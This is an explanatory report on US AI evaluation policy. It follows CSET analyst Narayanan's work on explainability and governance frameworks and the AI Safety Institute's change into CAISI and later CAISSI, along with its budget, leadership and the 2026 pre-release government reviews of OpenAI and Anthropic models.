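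A test of effectiveness checks whether the explanation works as intended for real people, for example whether viewers use it to find films they enjoy, or notice when a recommendation is based on something their children watched. An accurate explanation can fail this test if nobody reads it, and viewers may like a reassuring explanation that is false. Researchers therefore need both kinds of test. Observing what people do with the explanations provides stronger evidence than a survey of whether they like them.

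Other researchers have found the same problem outside recommendation systems. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), a review of more than 18,000 papers by a team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, found that only 0.7% provided evidence from people that the explanations worked. The CSET review found surveys in 19% of papers, but it covered a different field and counted different things. Tests with people also have limits. *Whom do Explanations Serve?* (2024), a survey of 124 user studies of explanations in recommendation systems, found that the participants often did not represent the real users.

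These reviews are good evidence about published research but weaker evidence about industry. A film service, for example, can test a new explanation on millions of customers without publishing the results, although it may be measuring clicks rather than understanding. Narayanan and her co-authors acknowledged that they did not know how much research practices influence developers, or whether their findings apply to other areas of AI.

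They advised policymakers to invest in standards for AI safety evaluations and in a workforce that can judge whether those evaluations work in different contexts. Without an agreed test, a company might comply with a law requiring "explainable" AI by presenting a few well-chosen examples. Standards could prevent that only if they defined what an explanation should help its users do, which is different for a radiologist and a film viewer.

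### The institute's own questions

The institute, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), later published a list of open problems in measuring AI. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, Keller, Steed and Bergman wrote that in many evaluations, researchers do not state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement is valid. One of their open questions is how to achieve construct validity, the extent to which a test measures the intended concept. For example, a benchmark's users may claim to have measured mathematical reasoning when they recorded only how often a model answers math problems correctly. Narayanan and her co-authors had found a similar problem with explainability, for which researchers had no shared definition.

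CAISI's staff also agreed with them about testing in the real world. Keller and colleagues wrote that evaluators often neglect testing after deployment, and they asked how well earlier tests predict a system's later performance and risks. Their other questions, which overlap with CSET's 2024 advice on red-teaming, were how to distinguish worst-case performance from average reliability, how to involve users and the public, and whether AI improves people's ability to do realistic biological laboratory work.

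On statistics, CAISI's agenda goes further than CSET's submission. Keller and colleagues criticized benchmark results that omit error bars or have no human baseline. In the hospital example, the software was required to flag 95% of urgent scans and flagged 93%. If only 200 of the 2,000 test scans were urgent, the margin of error would be about 3.5 percentage points, so the software's true rate could easily be 95%. With 2,000 urgent scans, the margin would fall to about 1.1 points, and the hospital could be fairly confident that the software fell short. The hospital would also need to know how many urgent scans its radiologists catch without the software.

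The agenda leaves out some topics that CSET's work addressed more specifically. It doesn't mention discrimination or explanations for users. It covers when evaluators can learn more from a model's reasoning and hidden activations (the numbers inside the model as it works) than from its answers alone, but this would help the people testing the system and not necessarily those using it. The agenda also doesn't say whether a developer, invited experts or an independent organization should run a test. It does cover when AI systems should evaluate other AI systems, which CSET did not discuss in 2024.

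CAISI presented its list as a selection of questions, so its agreement with CSET so far covers what needs work, not how to do it. The agenda also contains nothing on incident reporting, which could make it harder to answer one of its own questions, how to measure the effect of safeguards on real-world outcomes. If a safeguard is meant to prevent an accident that happens once in a million uses, there will probably be no accidents in a short trial with or without it. Evaluators would need incident records from many organizations over a long time.

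## The institute's mission, resources and change of focus

Donald Trump's victory in the 2024 election put the safety institute's future in doubt. He had promised at a rally in December 2023 to cancel Biden's executive order, and some Republican legislators had equated the institute's work with censorship of conservative speech, according to DC Journal's *AI and the Incoming Administration*.

Narayanan expected less disruption. Two weeks before the inauguration, Nover (2025), in *5 AI trends to watch in 2025*, quoted her prediction that "the incoming administration will continue to prioritize promoting AI safety," along with strengthening the domestic AI ecosystem and maintaining global leadership. Nover also paraphrased her as expecting lighter regulation but no major shift. Almost any administration would promote American AI, so her forecast should be judged mainly on whether this one continued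 to prioritize safety.

She was less sure about immigration. Trump had recently endorsed H-1B visas, which let employers hire foreign specialists, and she asked whether he would keep supporting them or find other ways to strengthen the AI workforce.

### Job cuts and a new name

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, but the institute stayed open. In February, NIST reportedly planned to dismiss about 500 probationary employees, with significant cuts at the institute. In the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* (2025), Jason Green-Lowe called the plans an alarming threat. In March, CNAS (2025) warned that dismantling the institute would be a self-inflicted wound. It argued that a single large AI disaster could destroy public trust and stall the industry, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had done to nuclear power.

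Both statements responded to reported plans, so the figure of 500 does not measure actual job losses. The administration kept the institute, and on June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said, as quoted in MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. The institute, however, could not enforce standards. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), CAISI would stay inside NIST and continue to write guidance and test systems.

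The center was now to focus on "demonstrable risks," such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The phrase was still on its official web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, in November 2026. Testing changed less than the new name suggests, because Kelly had also started with abilities that could threaten national security. But the center's list of tasks doesn't include discrimination or privacy, which CSET had counted among the harms of AI in 2024. Billing software that overcharges customers also poses a demonstrable risk in the ordinary sense, but it is very different from the official examples.

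Several of the center's other tasks concern international competition. It assesses rival countries' AI systems, including for hidden backdoors, and represents the United States abroad in opposing regulation that the US government considers burdensome.

CSET had meanwhile sent the White House advice on its planned AI Action Plan. CSET (2025) recommended more public research funding, lower barriers for new AI companies and a scholarship-for-service program. It also asked the government to prioritize reducing the information gap between itself and frontier AI companies. Testing models before release is one way to do that. These are CSET's positions, not specifically Narayanan's.

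The White House released the plan on July 23, 2025, and named NIST in many of its recommended actions, according to the Commerce Department's *Artificial Intelligence* page. The same month, it ordered NIST to cut topics such as misinformation from the AI RMF. By the end of the year, Narayanan's forecast had held up fairly well if "AI safety" meant testing for cyberattacks and weapons, but it was wrong if the term meant everything that NIST had called trustworthy AI under Biden.

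Her own writing that year was mostly about other subjects. In February she published an op-ed on international governance with Mia Hoffmann and Owen Daniels in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, *Will the Paris artificial intelligence summit set a unified approach to AI governance* (2025). In November she returned to domestic policy with a longer report.

### Finding a proposal's assumptions

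Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance at the Frontier*, offered policymakers a method for comparing AI governance proposals. For each proposal, they asked why to govern, what to govern, who governs and how. The answers help show what must be true for the proposal to work. If several proposals depend on the same assumption, a government can invest in making it true before choosing between them.

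They tried the method on five proposals: one from OpenAI, one from three civil society groups, one from academic researchers, a California bill and a congressional framework. OpenAI's 2023 approach left most of the work to its own teams, while the civil society groups wanted federal agencies to enforce the law and outside auditors to have full access to companies' data. Most of the proposals relied on skilled people and on workable processes and frameworks. There was no consensus among them on which techniques reduce risk best.

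The examples were out of date by the time the report came out, because OpenAI had disbanded one of the teams in its proposal and California had passed a different law. But the method still works on newer proposals. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) examined OpenAI's plan to require evaluation by CAISI before release. The table applies the four questions to that plan. The last column is an illustration and does not come from CSET.

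| Question | OpenAI's plan | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Why govern? | To find severe risks before release | Tests can reveal those risks in the time available |
| What to govern? | New frontier models | Officials can tell which models qualify |
| Who governs? | CAISI, with private assessors | CAISI has the staff and tools, and somebody sets up the private assessors |
| How to govern? | Mandatory evaluation with a deadline | Developers act on bad results, since CAISI can't block a release |

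The third assumption looks weakest. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so the requirement's effectiveness would depend on the center's capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology also questioned the need for private assessors. It thought the government might do the work faster and more independently, since there were only about five frontier laboratories to cover.

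Narayanan and her co-authors left the question of when to govern out of their method because the proposals they studied rarely discussed the order of their measures. This omission matters for OpenAI's plan, where whether the evaluation has any effect depends on a deadline.

The report also does not show which approach Narayanan prefers, since its four authors said they were not judging the proposals' merits. Her op-eds may not show it either. CSET describes her *Newsweek* piece with Oschinski as a challenge to the usual framing of innovation versus regulation, a position compatible with many policies.

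### Government testing before release

CAISI already tested models by agreement with their developers. According to CyberScoop, early in Trump's second term it began working informally with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to check whether models had offensive hacking skills or could help with biological or nuclear weapons. In May 2026 it made further testing agreements, and by then it had done more than 40 evaluations.

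A count gives little indication of what the testers could establish. In April, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) pointed out that the British government's AI Security Institute could not verify whether the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards worked, so the public had to take OpenAI's word for it. Even if the testers had found a problem, OpenAI would have had no obligation to listen to them.

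Trump kept the government's review of new models voluntary in Executive Order 14409. OpenAI said in early June that it would comply (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). But the government soon went beyond review. Anthropic revoked access to its frontier models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a rare Commerce Department directive, and officials then asked OpenAI to limit its next release (Axios, 2026, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*).

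The government removed its export controls on Fable at the end of the month, though Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, still called US policy "a mess". Anthropic restored the model worldwide on July 1, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI at first sold its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to customers the government had cleared. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement. OpenAI then scheduled the general release for July 9 (Holmberg 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*).

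These interventions went well beyond Biden's reporting requirement, which had left companies free to decide when to release a model. They also make Narayanan's forecast harder to judge, because the administration did prioritize one kind of safety, and did so more forcefully than almost anyone had expected in January 2025.

It had not published a standard for these decisions. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay written while the restrictions were in force, argued that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a powerful model cleared. It predicted that officials would therefore refuse every request until they had some kind of standard. Both companies released their models within weeks, so that prediction was too pessimistic. But the essay's complaint is still valid, because a developer could not tell from either decision what the next model would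 have to pass.

ThreatCluster's *Government Review of OpenAI's Sol Model Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), a summary of press coverage, says the review of Sol took 12 days and mentions direct technical discussions between OpenAI's engineers and senior officials. TechCrunch included comments from Narayanan in its July 9 article on how the government reached its decision. CSET's *How did the government decide OpenAI's frontier model was safe to release?* (2026) describes the article as being about the lack of transparency in these reviews. This description covers TechCrunch's theme and does not establish what Narayanan said or how she thinks the government should clear models.

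The process did not become more open afterward. The White House finalized a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by mid-September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for information about the framework and reached an agreement with the government in September. But the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

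The government has a reasonable case for keeping some of this secret. A developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to pass them, and a detailed biological test might help someone build a weapon. But the government could publish who makes the decision, what kinds of ability it tests for and how a company can appeal without revealing the questions.

Companies taking part in the process seem fairly content with it. Altman called the voluntary review of OpenAI's Astra model a "productive process" in an interview with Lutnick, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). He had good reason to be polite, because Lutnick's department ran the testing center and OpenAI was about to release the model.

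### Who runs the center

CAISI's leadership was unstable throughout this period. The table combines information from Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) and Morris's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| April | The administration hires a director and fires him within days; Chris Fall replaces him |
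| About April | Lutnick invites two White House officials, Michael Kratsios (science and technology) and Sean Cairncross (cybersecurity), to help manage the center |
| July | Fall resigns; Arvind Raman, NIST's director, becomes acting director |
| October | The White House plans to bring in three senior officials from the center, who will report to Kratsios and Cairncross |
| November | Two former officials say the center's officials recently received a request to report informally to a White House office |

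The institute was renamed a second time after Trump ordered the executive branch on September 29 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence," according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its duties, as listed on NIST's page, still include voluntary agreements and unclassified evaluations.

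Formally, the center still belongs to NIST. NIST hosts its page, the center works with NIST's staff on guidelines and voluntary standards, and NIST's director was still its acting head in November. The evidence about its new reporting lines is weaker. Reuters relayed a story from The Information that cited an unnamed White House official, and ABC News carried an Associated Press story based on two anonymous former officials. Both described control as moving toward the White House, though they differed in detail. The White House official blamed problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

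Another appointment could bring the center closer to the intelligence agencies. In October Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI czar, with a task force that had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). In late November Clayton was also due to take over the White House cyber office until the Senate confirmed a new director (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*). If the October plan still applies, some officials from NIST, a measurement-science agency, would report partly to Clayton.

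### Money and legal status

ABC News reported that CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, which would be around $80 million. It also described the center as tiny and reported that it had lost staff. Split among five frontier laboratories, CAISI's budget would come to $2 million for each, and the center also has to study Chinese models, help write standards and deal with foreign governments.

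Money is only part of the difficulty in hiring. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, noted that the people who build and stress-test the most capable models are often in their twenties and almost all work outside government. The median federal scientist or engineer is over 45. Although national security is not NIST's core mission, the think tank considered the agency a viable place for a technical team because it has flexible hiring rules, relatively high pay and technical credibility.

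Support for more capacity is bipartisan and extends to companies that the center tests. Senator Budd (2026), a Republican, wrote in June that using both public and private capacity to evaluate frontier AI would only become more critical. OpenAI asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. Companies that want to release models on schedule have an interest in the center being able to finish its tests on time.

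Narayanan's work generally supports investment. The explainability report and *AI Governance at the Frontier* both pointed to the need for skilled people, and CSET's Action Plan submission requested funding for research and training. None of these documents proposes a budget or staffing level for the institute.

The center also has a weak legal basis. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and other members tried to establish and fund the institute through a bill in 2024. In February 2025 he pledged to reintroduce legislation giving it statutory authority, according to Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role*. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology was still discussing a draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, not an enacted law. A statute could define the center's place in government and its duties, and require it to publish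 its results. Without one, the Commerce Secretary can reorganize it by announcement, as Lutnick did in 2025.

### Should NIST test models at all?

CNAS expert Keegan McBride argued in 2024 that testing models would put NIST's neutrality at risk. Brookings made the opposing case that the government needs permanent, nonpartisan technical staff who can evaluate the latest models and check whether developers have reduced specific risks.

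The early political attacks do not fit McBride's argument very well, because NIST's voluntary guidance had become political without anybody testing a model. Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* observed that people in Washington accused the institute of making AI "woke," although most of its staff worried about catastrophic risks. NIST itself had written about bias, misinformation and the environment in the AI RMF, and the White House targeted those subjects in July 2025.

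The events of 2026 are better evidence for him. Once officials were deciding when companies could release their most valuable products, the White House had a strong reason to want control over the testers. Some critics told the Associated Press that the center's findings could now be altered or muted to please the technology industry, though nobody has shown that this has happened. Others thought moving closer to the president might bring the center more prominence and money.

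Evaluations would have been political even if NIST had not been the one doing them. The government would still have worried about Fable and Sol in June, and would have had to rely on tests by the companies themselves or by another agency, perhaps one that publishes even less. The case for having government testers is therefore stronger after 2026 than before. McBride was right that the work would put pressure on NIST, and Congress has done little to protect the agency from it.

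It would help if CAISI published its test results, as the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration does. That agency, which also sets safety standards, crashes cars into walls and shares the data with the public, so buyers and manufacturers can check its work. By August 2026, CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, and members of Congress began asking why that month. In late November, the assessment featured on the center's page was of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model.
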